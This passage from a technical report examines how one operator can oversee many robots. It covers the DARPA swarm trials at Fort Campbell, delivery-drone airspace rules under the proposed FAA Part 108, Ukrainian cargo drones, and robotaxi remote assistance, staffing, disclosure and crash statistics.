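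The drones relied on GPS, which could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so two drones with reported positions 2 metres apart might have been about to collide. An error shared by both drones does not change the measured distance between them, but reflections from buildings can affect each receiver differently. The drones were also too cheap to carry the sensors and computers needed to detect and avoid other drones quickly. They exchanged positions through a base station that they could reach only in direct line of sight, so a drone's neighbours could stop receiving its position when it flew behind a building. Taranta and colleagues name this as a collision risk. Their own robots could also pass messages directly to each other.

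The Raytheon team therefore added other precautions. It aimed to park robots 5 metres apart, sent groups of drones to separate parts of the town, and gave each drone a random cruising height between 25 and 50 metres. If every height in that range is equally likely, two drones still have about a 15 percent chance of being less than 2 metres apart in height. With 60 drones in the air, about 270 pairs would be that close in height.

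Northrop Grumman's team set boundaries with no-go zones. It loaded data on kerbs, walls and power lines, and the operator drew more zones by hand round trees missing from the map. Planning software recommended routes around the zones, but the robots did not have to follow those routes, so the zones seem to have been instructions rather than enforced limits. The team's quadcopters did have software that used a forward-facing depth camera and could change their speed and direction to avoid obstacles. The team modified this software so that a drone could briefly switch it off to turn on the spot.

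### Too many robots for the launch area

DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. Brown and Adams calculated that the area at Fort Campbell had room for only 206 of the 240 robots planned for the final exercise if the robots kept their safety distances, and that the site the organisers had considered earlier had room for 130.

In 1,600 simulated runs across the two sites, 60 drones took off to inspect twelve buildings. Wider spacing in the launch area reduced the total time drones spent blocked. Launching in two or three waves usually helped too, but adding more waves sometimes made congestion worse. The number of blockages was a misleading measure. Tightly packed drones often had fewer blockages because they were stuck in the launch area too long to encounter new ones.

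On 16 November 2021, the team placed 91 real robots in the launch area and deployed 74 of them, many more than once. In the first hour, Brown and Adams counted 241 blockages of up to a minute and very few longer ones. Of those 241, 195 lasted less than 30 seconds. A 30-second wait uses 2.5 to 5 percent of the flight time on a battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes. Simulations of the same plan produced blockages at similar times (a correlation of 0.82) and of similar length, so the simulator seems useful for planning launches.

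These figures measure how much waiting the safety distances and other obstacles caused. Neither Brown and Adams nor Taranta and colleagues report how often two robots came closer than the limits allowed. GPS logs could not have settled this, because an error of 5 metres can hide a breach of a 2-metre limit.

### How hard the commander worked

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders over twelve shifts. Eight shifts took place in the mock town. The other four moved to a hotel conference room because of rain and used only virtual robots. Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used the interface three to eight hours a week.

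A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload estimate between 0 and 100. It classed 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. No estimate was in the underload range.

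The table gives the number of robots prepared for some of the shifts, although the commanders did not always deploy them all.

| Shift, November 2021 | Real robots | Virtual robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, mid-afternoon, hotel | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 13th | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16th, with official visitors | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, from noon | 81 to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18th, morning | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
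| 18th, afternoon, two commanders | 140 | 50 | 0% (one commander measured) |

Overload did not simply rise with the number of robots. The highest share of estimates in overload came from the hotel session, with 26 virtual robots. The longest spell of overload came on the 17th, when the team had launched only two real drones and the commander was struggling with a failing network. On the 16th, 16.2 percent of the estimates were in overload while the visitors watched, compared with 4.7 percent afterwards. The commander usually gave blocked drones time to free themselves, but that day stepped in sooner to keep the robots moving for the audience.

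One commander felt most overloaded when having to select each robot by hand. This was necessary because the dispatcher sometimes assigned real drones to a job meant for virtual ones, which could have endangered staff in the launch area. As in the laboratory studies of fan-out, the attention each robot needed mattered more than the number of robots.

The 3.1 percent figure is only a rough estimate. Adams and colleagues expected visual workload to be a main part of the job, but could not measure it because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This constant can hide both overload and boredom, because it pulls every estimate towards the middle. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift, so they replaced the missing readings with random values from its usual range. Stress probably made one commander's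 physical workload look too high, because it raises the heart rate.

### How many robots, and what they achieved

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy 100 robots. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different robots in two hours, but some were virtual, and they were not all active at the same time. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* puts the number at 130. In the shifts that Adams and colleagues list, the team prepared more than 118 real robots only once, for a shift that two commanders shared.

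Northrop Grumman's team provides better evidence that one operator can direct more than a hundred real robots. Taranta and colleagues report 174 in use at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But they did not measure the operator's workload, so no published result includes a workload measurement for one person directing that many real robots.

Adams and colleagues also say that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no score for what the robots achieved. Taranta and colleagues report that their ground robots could not position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so their team took part mainly in the scouting phase. In one run with 100 robots, the team found about 600 of the printed codes in roughly 20 minutes. The exercises therefore provide more evidence about searching a town from outside than about the assault that the scenario required.

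### Crashes and late data

On 17 November, gusts reached 28 miles an hour, the strongest the Raytheon team had experienced during a shift. The commander launched the plan at 13:31, and almost immediately drones of the oldest model began to fall. The interface was not receiving the robots' positions, so the commander could not start recalling the remaining drones of that model until 13:37. Adams and colleagues suspect that the drones stopped correcting themselves after the wind tilted them beyond their configured maximum, a failure that a separation check would not have prevented.

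On another occasion, the position data was at least 30 seconds late. "We were flying blind," one commander said. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 150 metres in 30 seconds, about half the width of the town.

Adams and colleagues do not say how many drones fell. Taranta and colleagues mention "occasional vehicle collisions with the environment" and repairs on site, but they don't give a count either. They brought 274 robots to field 174, which left 100 spares. Without the number of crashes and the hours flown, nobody can calculate an accident rate for either team.

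### Who guarded safety

According to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, the technology could let a single service member operate hundreds of drones at once. At Fort Campbell, this was true only of the person entering the commands. Taranta and colleagues list the people who ran Northrop Grumman's robots:

| Role | Number | Main job |
|---|---|---|
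| Swarm commander | 1 | Decides on the mission plan but does not command the robots |
| Swarm operator | 1 | Turns the plan into plays and sends them |
| Health engineer | 1 | Monitors the network and the robots, and fixes faults remotely |
| Field operations officer | 1 | Manages launch, recovery and repairs, and is responsible for operational safety |
| Field support | 8 or 9 | Place and recover robots, and watch for danger |

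A network engineer also helped, bringing the total to 13 or 14 people, or about 13 robots per person. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer support staff as the technology matures. They attribute the field operations officer's role partly to the test's short-lived batteries and safety requirements.

The Raytheon team's commander also relied on other people to keep the exercises safe. Spotters stood in the field with walkie-talkies, and the commander checked that everyone was at a safe distance before launching. Staff changed batteries and revived neutralised drones only after many of the drones had landed. Visitors had to stay in observation areas. The exercises therefore did not test whether the robots could keep clear of people without this help, as they would have to in a town with residents.

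## Drones in service: one operator, many aircraft

Delivery drones once needed people in the field as well. Zipline, an American delivery company, says visual observers used to stand along a route and watch the sky during each delivery. If one observer can cover two miles, a ten-mile route needs five, no matter how few people direct the drones. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, let Zipline fly without observers. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reports that the approval covered only Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, and would expire in September 2025. Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, obtained a similar exemption.

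In these services, as in the research on robot groups, a person sets the goal, the drone flies itself, and separate safety checks limit what it can do on the way. The services have much less use for formations or painted densities, because a delivery drone flies to one address and back. Other drones are just traffic, and the easiest way to keep clear of them is to plan routes that do not conflict.

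### Booking the air in advance

Zipline and Wing have flown drones in the same Dallas-area airspace without observers since August 2024. According to 50SkyShades, the FAA had never before authorised several companies to do this in one area. The companies exchange their planned routes through a system called Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM). Drone News Africa quotes the FAA as saying that "the industry manages the airspace with rigorous FAA safety oversight".

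Two plans conflict only if they put drones in the same block of air at the same time. Suppose a Zipline drone has reserved the air above a road junction from 12:00:00 to 12:00:40, and a Wing drone requests it from 12:00:30 to 12:01:10. The plans overlap by ten seconds, so the Wing drone has to leave at least ten seconds later or take another route. If both then keep to their plans, neither has to compute a safe speed relative to the other.

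Wind can disrupt this schedule. A drone that plans to cover 8 kilometres at 25 metres a second should arrive after 320 seconds. If a headwind slows it by a tenth, it arrives 36 seconds late, near the end of a 40-second slot. Longer slots allow for such delays but reduce the number of flights the junction can take, from 90 an hour with 40-second slots to 30 with two-minute slots.

A route check is also weaker than an enforced limit because it covers only the plan. An onboard system still has to keep the drone inside its reserved airspace.

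The companies tested the Dallas system in simulation in 2023, then in thousands of live flights. Even 3,000 flights without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of one per 1,000 flights. Flights that never came near another company's drone also don't test whether exchanging routes works.

### Ceilings and geofences

An altitude ceiling keeps drones away from most other aircraft without any exchange of data. The FAA's *Written Re-evaluation of the 2024 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2025) notes that current exemptions for package delivery forbid flight above 400 feet, and gives typical cruising heights of 150 to 375 feet. A drone at 375 feet is only 25 feet below the limit, so it needs an accurate height reading.

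Helicopters share low-altitude airspace with drones. Their industry association, VAI, raised this problem when the FAA reviewed the environmental effects of drone delivery across the United States. VAI's *FAA pre-releases FONSI for UAS drone delivery PEA* (2026) reports that the FAA considered the problem outside the scope of that review. The FAA's resulting *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026) is therefore not evidence that drones and helicopters stay apart.

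A geofence limits horizontal movement in the same way, but the drone needs room to stop before the boundary. A multirotor drone flying at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. A half-second reaction time adds 10 metres, and allowing for a position error of 5 metres brings the total to 65 metres.

Some delivery drones have fixed wings and cannot stop in the air. At 30 metres a second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, such a drone turns in a circle with a radius of about 160 metres. With the same reaction time and position error, it has to start turning about 180 metres before the boundary. A 180-metre strip along every edge makes small delivery areas impractical for these drones.

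A stored boundary holds no information about a crane that went up last week or a helicopter that is passing through.

### A standard for backup controllers

The F-16's automatic pull-up and the Simplex architecture both rely on a simple controller that takes over from a more complicated one. ASTM International, a standards organisation, has turned this idea into a design standard, F3269, for aircraft with functions that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network that plans the route.

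Under F3269, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with limits the designers set in advance. When the aircraft is about to break a limit, a switch transfers control from the unverified function to a recovery function.

In the geofence example, the monitor would let the planner fly the drone until it was 65 metres from the boundary. The recovery function would then brake the drone and make it hover. A designer can add more recovery functions, such as one that lands the drone if the battery is too low to hover.

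This is the last-moment takeover that drivers in the racing simulator found unpredictable. It probably bothers a delivery supervisor less, since nobody is steering the drone when it happens. But the supervisor still has to find out that the takeover happened, and why, before sending the drone on.

F3269 describes how to build a safeguard. A drone can comply with the standard and still have a monitor that switches too late, for example because a heavy package has lengthened the braking distance. Only flight records can show how often that happens.

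### Detecting other aircraft

Drones carry detect-and-avoid systems, which look for other aircraft and change the drone's course if one comes too close. They need these systems because booked routes and geofences don't protect against a light aircraft whose pilot doesn't know about the drone. According to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*, Wing's drones first check for traffic using ADS-B, a radio signal many aircraft use to broadcast their position, then use detect-and-avoid technology to watch for threats along the way.

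A drone flying at 30 metres a second and a light aircraft flying head-on towards it at 60 close at 90 metres a second. If the drone takes ten seconds to detect the aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and descend out of its path, it must start detecting the aircraft at least 900 metres away. An ADS-B signal carries much further. Without one, the drone's own sensors have to find a small aircraft at nearly a kilometre, possibly against a cluttered background.

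Zipline tested its onboard system over tens of thousands of miles and in tens of thousands of encounters with aircraft. The company compiled these figures itself, and they don't show how often the system succeeded. Even if the system had succeeded in 30,000 encounters in a row, its failure rate could still be one in 10,000.

The ten-second calculation also explains why the person overseeing the flights is a poor safeguard against a collision. Someone watching twenty drones on a screen would have to notice the right one, understand the situation and act before the drone had to begin its own manoeuvre.

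### What the overseer would have to do under Part 108

American delivery companies fly under individual approvals. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) on Zipline's service in Dallas–Fort Worth refers to an exemption under a drone law and a certificate to carry other people's goods for payment. Its decision of the same title on Wing in Central Florida refers to the same two kinds of approval.

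In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The rule was not yet final as of early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version had been under federal review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December.

The proposal would move responsibility from a pilot to a company. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists two positions that larger or riskier operations would have to fill. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot's certificate.

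The FAA reasons that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). Some pilots disagreed. A counterproposal in DroneXL (2025) would add an option for low-risk flights in which a certificated pilot flies by hand or follows a simple programmed route. It would leave the rule for automated flights mostly unchanged, so the dispute is less about whether one person may oversee many drones than about whether everyone must fly that way.

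Under Part 108, the FAA would judge each proposal to fly several drones individually rather than fix the number of drones per person. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, points to a clause that forbids a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than they can manage safely in both normal conditions and emergencies.

Accounting for emergencies could greatly reduce the number of drones one coordinator can supervise. The FAA estimates that a typical delivery takes 10 to 40 minutes round trip. If a 20-minute trip needs one minute of attention, the fan-out formula gives 20 drones per coordinator. But if a storm forces all 20 to divert within five minutes, the coordinator has only 15 seconds for each. If each diversion takes the coordinator a minute, one person can manage only five drones. To keep 20 drones per coordinator, a company has to automate the diversion or let the coordinator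 land or recall the whole group with one command.

Part 108 could also produce better evidence than companies publish now. Operators would have to report each drone's flight hours, any loss of control or communication, and any malfunction that takes a drone into an area where it may not fly. The FAA could then calculate how often malfunctions break a boundary limit per flight hour. The fact sheet does not list cases where two drones pass too close without damage, so the FAA could not use these reports to calculate a rate for broken separation limits.

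### Who gives way to whom

Under the proposed rules, drones would have to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative. Whether they would also have to yield to aircraft that broadcast nothing would depend on the location. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) sets out the proposed exceptions.

| Where they meet | Who gives way if the crewed aircraft is not broadcasting | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
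|---|---|---|
| Class B or C airspace, around busier airports | The drone | Yes |
| Over the most densely populated areas | The drone | Yes |
| Elsewhere, while the aircraft takes off or lands at an airport or heliport | The drone | No |
| Everywhere else | The crewed aircraft | No |

In the last case, the separation limit changes from an enforced limit to an instruction to a human pilot, who has to see a small drone in time to avoid it. At 90 metres a second, a pilot who spots the drone 300 metres away has just over three seconds to react.

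In the third case, a drone near a small airfield would have to give way to an aircraft that it might be unable to detect. The proposal also forbids drones to interfere with airport traffic, so companies would presumably have to route them away from such airfields.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments dealt with the right-of-way rule. Many commenters objected that crewed aircraft cannot practically yield to drones, or that the rules would vary confusingly from place to place. Others argued that the detection equipment was too expensive and unproven. A popular proposal was to require every low-flying aircraft to broadcast its position, perhaps with a cheap portable device. A smaller group thought drone operators should bear more of the cost and drones should detect other aircraft themselves.

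In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to ask about such devices, including whether they can warn a pilot when they stop working. If a transmitter fails without warning, a drone can't detect the aircraft, but the pilot still expects the drone to give way. Ryan also mentions a later report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, which found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

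The European Union has stricter rules for some of its airspace. Member states can designate U-space zones, where each drone flight needs an authorisation and the service provider must check that the flight does not overlap with another in space and time. Crewed aircraft that enter such a zone without air traffic control must make themselves electronically visible. This removes the hardest detection problem for drones, but only inside these zones and only if everyone's transmitter works. Outside them, companies generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment of the particular operation, which is closer to the present American system.

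### Ukraine's cargo drones

Soldiers have a stronger reason than delivery companies to let one operator send many drones, but they have fewer ways to keep the drones apart. They cannot rely on satellite positioning, and they will not publish the drones' routes.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how the Da Vinci Wolves battalion uses drones to supply troops at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software computes routes for the whole group that should prevent collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click in a single interface and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

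The staggered takeoff probably provides much of the separation. Drones that leave 30 seconds apart and fly the same route at 15 metres a second are 450 metres apart. If each drone had a navigation error of 100 metres, they would still be at least 250 metres apart.

Flying the end of each flight by hand limits how many drones one operator can handle. Suppose a flight lasts 20 minutes and the operator flies the last two minutes by hand. The operator can then keep at most ten drones busy, and only if they arrive at least two minutes apart. If they arrive every 30 seconds, the next three arrive while the first is still under manual control and have to wait in the air, close to the enemy and to each other.

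The ministry describes collision prevention as part of the route planning, which suggests an advance check like the one in Dallas. It does not say whether software checks distances during the flight or can override the operator once manual control begins. It also calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare and attributes this partly to secure communications, but an enemy may be able to jam a radio link it cannot read.

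The ministry reports that the battalion's cargo deliveries doubled within a month. Most research on robot groups lacks such results from actual service. But more drones, more crews or better weather could also have increased deliveries, and the ministry does not say how large the groups were or how many drones were lost or collided. The ministry is also promoting the technology and wants to extend it to other units.

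### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The US military wants software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet in the air, on land and at sea. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a competition to build this software, which it calls an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", with up to $100 million in awards. The software should turn spoken, typed or touch commands into tasks for vehicles from different manufacturers. Companies must pass a series of increasingly difficult trials, and those that fail one drop out.

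On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) repeats the claim that the software cuts the operator's workload but gives no measurements. The Pentagon plans to publish results when the competition ends. Until then, the OFFSET exercises remain a better guide to the workload of such an operator.

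Some products already cover part of the task. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* names Anduril's Lattice, which combines sensor data and lets operators assign tasks at a high level. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes an orchestrator, Fury, that gives each vehicle its task in natural language and enforces constraints on timing, priorities and "operational authorities".

Rules on who may authorise force are a different kind of limit from a minimum distance. To enforce them, software needs data on who may approve an attack, whether that person has done so, and which target and period the approval covers. A group of drones can satisfy either limit while breaking the other. For example, ten drones could keep the minimum distance from each other throughout an attack that nobody authorised.

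Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, calls the human "the ethical decision maker" and wants that person to always understand what the system is doing and why. Software can keep a weapon locked until a person gives approval, but it has much less basis for checking whether that person approved the right target. The Waymo car in Austin has the same weakness.

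A larger fleet also leaves less time for each decision. If twelve vehicles request approval within a minute, the operator has five seconds for each, and the system's default determines what happens to requests that go unanswered. If weapons stay locked without approval, an unanswered request means only a missed chance to fire. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, so the attack would have gone ahead if the operator was too busy to respond.

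## Robotaxis in service: remote assistance and what companies disclose

Cars were among the first machines to use control barrier functions. In 2014, researchers applied one to adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed a driver has chosen but slows down behind other cars. The gap to the car ahead, in metres, had to be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second, or 36 metres at 20 metres per second. The software treated this gap as a strict limit and could give up the chosen speed to maintain it.

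### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, also takes account of how hard each car can brake. The car behind must keep at least this distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The response time ρ is how long the car behind takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B.

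If both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second and the response time is 0.5 seconds, the car behind covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. It may also accelerate during that time at 2 metres per second squared (a), which adds 0.25 metres and brings its speed to 21 metres a second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared (b), it then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared (B) and stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

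The guarantee depends on the braking figures, as it does for robots. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared while the car in front can still brake at 8, the safe distance rises to 59 metres, so a car that stays 40 metres back is 19 metres too close. The rule also covers only the gap ahead, so a car that brakes hard to keep that gap may be hit from behind by a driver following too closely.

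RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and blocked views. Mobileye says its driving system applies RSS, and the chipmaker Nvidia published a comparable method, Safety Force Field, in 2019. Robotaxi companies have disclosed less about their limits. In their 2026 letters to Senator Markey, all seven companies described what their vehicles do when a person gives them advice, but none gave a formula, a minimum distance or an assumed braking rate. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the companies enforce a separation limit in the strict sense, or how large it is.

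The formula shows why a remote operator cannot be responsible for avoiding collisions at speed. If the car had to wait 3 seconds for a person to respond, the safe distance in the example would be about 129 metres.

### How a car gets help

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote agents. Software assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent may check whether the car is clean or empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car compares the advice with its sensor data, then uses or rejects it. The agent then returns to the pool.

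The car keeps driving or stays safely stopped while it waits for an agent to respond. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests on its own before an agent answers, and it sometimes sends one even when it could confidently proceed. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people.

At Motional, the car usually stops or slows to a crawl before a remote agent gets involved. The car sends its plan with its request for help, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's agents also approve or suggest driving choices, and its vehicles can reject, adjust or delay what an agent suggests. Neither company's agents can steer, brake or accelerate.

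Aurora's trucks must also stay safe even if nobody answers a request for help. A truck that gets no reply would, for example, pull off the freeway. Engineers call the resulting stopped state a minimal risk condition. Markey's office objects that this fallback assumes a vehicle can always reach a safe place without guidance, although it may have requested help because it could not determine what to do. Stopping in a traffic lane also creates a new risk while reducing another.

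Tesla's operators have more power. Besides driving a car as a last resort, they can change its path and nudge it forwards or backwards. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 miles an hour. The software also limits acceleration, and before accepting a command it checks the connection and the car's condition.

At 10 miles an hour, a car moves 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the operator needs another second to react, the car travels almost 6 metres before it starts to brake. The speed cap keeps this distance short, but a pedestrian can be closer than that. The safeguards listed in Tesla's letter do not include a check for obstacles while the operator drives, so it is unclear whether the car would stop itself before hitting something.

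Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move a short distance at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only detailed staffing figures from a large fleet. On 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The 70 include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer were available for routine questions.

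A commentary quoted by Human Progress cites this ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help. The ratio does rule out people secretly driving the fleet remotely, because 70 people could drive at most 70 cars at once, or 2.3 percent of the fleet. But it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars need advice.

Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 paid trips and driving 4 million miles a week at the time. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer took a minute and no agent was ever idle, they could give about 706,000 answers a week, or about 1.8 per trip and one every 6 miles. The true number could be anywhere from almost none to that maximum, which would be higher if answers were shorter.

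The number of agents a fleet needs depends on how often the cars send requests for help and how long agents take to answer each one. The rates in this table are illustrative because Waymo publishes neither figure.

| Requests per car per hour | Time per answer | Agents busy on average, 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 50 |
| 6 | 10 seconds | 50 |
| 1 | 20 seconds | 17 |
| 3 | 1 minute | 150 |

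The cars in the first row create 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 50 people. The fan-out formula gives the same result, one agent for every 60 cars. If the requests arrived independently, only about one in 200 would have to wait with a staff of 70.

A fleet with enough agents for an average hour may have too few when help matters most. If requests tripled, this fleet would need 150 agents to keep up. In ten minutes, 1,500 requests would arrive and the 70 agents on duty could answer 700, leaving 800 cars waiting. The next car to request help would wait more than 11 minutes. Requests can surge like this because cars in the same city often face the same problem at the same time, as they did when the traffic lights failed in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

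A company can also limit demand for remote help. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are, and can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis. Offering fewer robotaxis helps when requests rise slowly, but it can't help cars already on the road when the power fails.

Waymo has grown since February without publishing a newer count of agents. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial service in September, compared with six cities in February, and notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size. Waymo says that better software has steadily reduced the number of requests per mile. Expansion into new cities could increase that number, because Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

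### Delays

Markey's office asked the companies how long a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and a remote operator. The table shows the one-way delays in milliseconds, with a dash where the office reports no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | – |
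| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. Delay matters most for Tesla, because its operators can drive the cars remotely, but Tesla did not say how long its delay is.

When a remote agent advises a car, network delay matters less than the time the agent takes to answer. Waymo says only that an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, the extra 100 milliseconds from using an agent in the Philippines adds 2 percent to the wait. The overseas connection is slower, as Markey's office says, but the larger risk is that the scene changes while the agent is thinking. That risk is most serious when the question concerns a signal or a gesture, because the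 car cannot easily check the answer.

About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driver's licence and training in US road rules, but not a US licence. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented risk. Waymo replies that these agents never drive the cars and that its US staff handle the most complex tasks. Waymo has not published error rates for the two groups, which would help settle the dispute.

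### What the companies withhold

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said the raw number of requests is not material to judging its system. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because companies measure help differently. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

Companies could resolve the reasonable objection about definitions by publishing the number of requests per thousand miles, the share that an agent answered, and the share of answers that changed the car's path. Motional already discloses some data, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. Because the total number of interactions is unknown, these figures show that the reasons for help have changed but not whether the cars need less help.

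Better measures of safety would be how often agents give wrong advice and how often the car rejects it. The second would show how reliably cars ignore dangerous advice, as promised. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but it has not published the results. The Austin school-bus case shows that the cars do not reject all unsafe advice.

Markey also asked for a list of crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

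Waymo had the inspection company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres and confirmed that the work followed the industry's best-practice guide and counted as assistance, not remote driving. An audit of this kind covers training and procedures, so it can't replace a count of the wrong answers that remote assistants give.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

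Companies are more open about crashes, which they must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. In September 2026, Waymo announced results covering more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June. Its cars drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
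|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts every such crash in which its car made contact with another road user or object, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous, Waymo gives more weight to those where its cars drive most.

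Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

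The difference is also too large to be due to chance. The percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The data are much weaker on deaths alone, because human drivers would have had only three or four over this distance at the national average of roughly one death per 80 million miles.

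The choice of human drivers matters more, because Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. This is the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis change safety on today's roads, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo says nobody has good enough data on the miles such drivers travel. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow.

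Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates called an earlier version of the data incomplete. Waymo itself chose the comparison, but other researchers can check it because the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download Waymo's mileage and list of crashes.

The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, almost half of all their injury crashes, compared with the 169 human drivers would have had. A following-distance rule could prevent only the rear-end crashes in which the Waymo car was behind, and the figures do not separate these from the ones in which it was in front.

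### Why a low crash rate can hide broken limits

Most broken limits do not end in a crash. A car can follow too closely for an hour without harm if the car in front never brakes hard. As an illustration, if one broken limit in 1,000 led to a crash with an injury, Waymo's rate of 0.67 such crashes per million miles would be compatible with 670 broken limits per million miles, or about 2,700 a week at the mileage of February 2026.

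An average over all miles also hides failures in rare situations. If a car meets a flashing railway crossing once every 10,000 miles and wrongly drives across one time in 100, it commits one violation per million miles. Nearly all of these violations would end without a collision, so the crash rate would hardly change. The useful measure is the number of violations per encounter, calculated separately for each limit.

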